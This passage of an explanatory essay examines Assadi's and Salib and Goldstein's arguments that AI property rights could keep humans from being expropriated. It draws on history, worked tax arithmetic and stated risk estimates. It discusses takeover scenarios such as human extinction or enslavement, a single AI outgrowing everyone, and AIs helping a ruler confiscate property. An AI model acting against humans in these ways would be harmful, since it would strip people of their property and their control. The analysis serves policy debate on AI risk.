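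Most of those who moved to the island died there. Assadi also describes the Tasmanians as basically extinct, which their descendants reject. Tasmania has an Aboriginal community today, including many descendants of Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait. The case supports Assadi's view that sudden contact between very unequal societies is dangerous, but it gives less support to his view that being able to communicate and make agreements protects the weaker side.

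British India is better evidence for him. Some Indian princes, including the rulers of Hyderabad, kept their land and titles throughout British rule. Independent India took over Hyderabad in 1948. When the British annexed several other states in the 1840s and 1850s, they alarmed the remaining rulers and helped cause the great rebellion of 1857. The British government then promised to respect the princes' rights and largely stopped annexing their states. Here expropriation did make others fear that they were next, and the British suffered badly as a result. But the British also needed the princes, because a small number of officials couldn't govern the whole country without them.

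Fear also spread, on a much smaller scale, in Portugal. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who explains that the Inquisition seized the property of merchants it arrested. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't collect a debt from someone in prison. AIs would have a similar reason to object to someone taking humans' property only if they traded with those humans or lent them money.

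### Losing property lawfully

Humans could lose most of their property without anyone breaking a rule. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land, and give up most of the rest of their land in partly forced sales. Assadi said on AXRP that this plan was economically rational, though he did not call it just. His argument is mainly about total seizure, and he accepts that humans might end up with less than the law promised them.

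Taxes could have the same effect. In the earlier example, an acre of wheat earns 300 a year, and a company will pay 3,000 a year to put solar panels on it. Suppose a land tax takes 80 percent of what each acre could earn in its best use. A family growing wheat then owes 2,400 a year on an acre that earns it 300, so it has to sell. A buyer who wants a 10 percent return will pay 6,000 for the acre, because it earns 600 a year after tax. Without the tax, it would have sold for 30,000.

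AIs' fear of being next does little to prevent this. Every landowner pays the same rate, so an AI that already uses its land for solar panels can easily afford the tax and may get the money back in public services. The outcome depends on who receives the revenue. If the government shared it equally among citizens, a family with an average amount of land would get back what it paid.

A slower tax could also transfer a lot of wealth. Suppose everyone pays 2 percent of their property each year and the government spends all of it on things that benefit only AIs. If human wealth would otherwise have grown as fast as the economy, the human share of wealth would halve in about 34 years.

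British rule in India offers a precedent for a system of property surviving while many of the original owners lose what they own. In 1793 the East India Company recognised Bengal's landholders as owners of their estates in return for a fixed yearly payment. The payment was high, and an owner who missed the deadline could lose the estate at auction. Over the next two decades, a large share of Bengal's estates changed hands this way, and the buyers held secure titles.

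Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often own property safely in countries where they can't vote. Governments rarely tax them out of existence, because that would mean losing the benefits of trading with them. Humans who had nothing to trade wouldn't have that protection, so they would need votes to keep their property safe.

A strict limit on taxes would protect human owners, but it would also stop governments from supporting people who own little. A better rule might exempt a modest home and its plot, or let the owner postpone the tax until the home is sold. Humans would still need enough influence to prevent the rule's repeal.

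### Human rulers

Humans carried out all of these expropriations, and full automation could make it easier for them to do so again. In the owned-AI version, AIs have no property of their own to protect. Whether they would help a ruler take other people's property depends on whether they obey the ruler or the law.

A ruler would lose less by confiscating property if AIs did all the work than rulers have in the past. Russian peasants planted less when the state took their grain, but robots on a confiscated farm would plant as much as before. Private owners might still stop investing or move their money abroad, but this would hurt a ruler whose own AIs could plan and build new factories much less than one who depended on private owners.

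A ruler could also change the law later. When India's princes gave up their states after independence, the government promised them yearly payments and wrote the promise into the constitution. In 1971 parliament amended the constitution and abolished the payments. Few voters saw why the country should keep paying former princes for doing nothing, and other property owners had little reason to think they would be next.

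Protecting human property is one of the better reasons for letting AIs own property too. A ruler who seized human shares would then alarm AI shareholders as well, and would find it hard to run an automated economy against the wishes of the AIs that did the work. For this to work, the AIs would have to see the humans' shares as no different from their own.

### Assadi's estimate

On the AXRP podcast, Assadi estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance of a disaster such as human extinction or slavery if the world followed his advice. He thought the risk might be twice as high without AI property rights. He attributed much of the remaining risk to the possibility of a single AI quickly outgrowing everyone else, which property rights can't prevent.

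These numbers are one person's guesses, and he gave them with some hesitation. For comparison, Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers gave, on average, about a 19 percent chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, with extinction or a similarly bad result. Assadi works for Mechanize, whose business depends on laboratories continuing to build more capable AI, so he has an interest in believing that the risk is low.

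Filan distinguished between reducing the risk and making it low. Someone who thinks the danger is 80 percent could accept that property rights would halve it and still expect a 40 percent chance of disaster. Assadi's range covers only the worst outcomes. He expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of humans and AIs, and he expects some people to lose their property in them.
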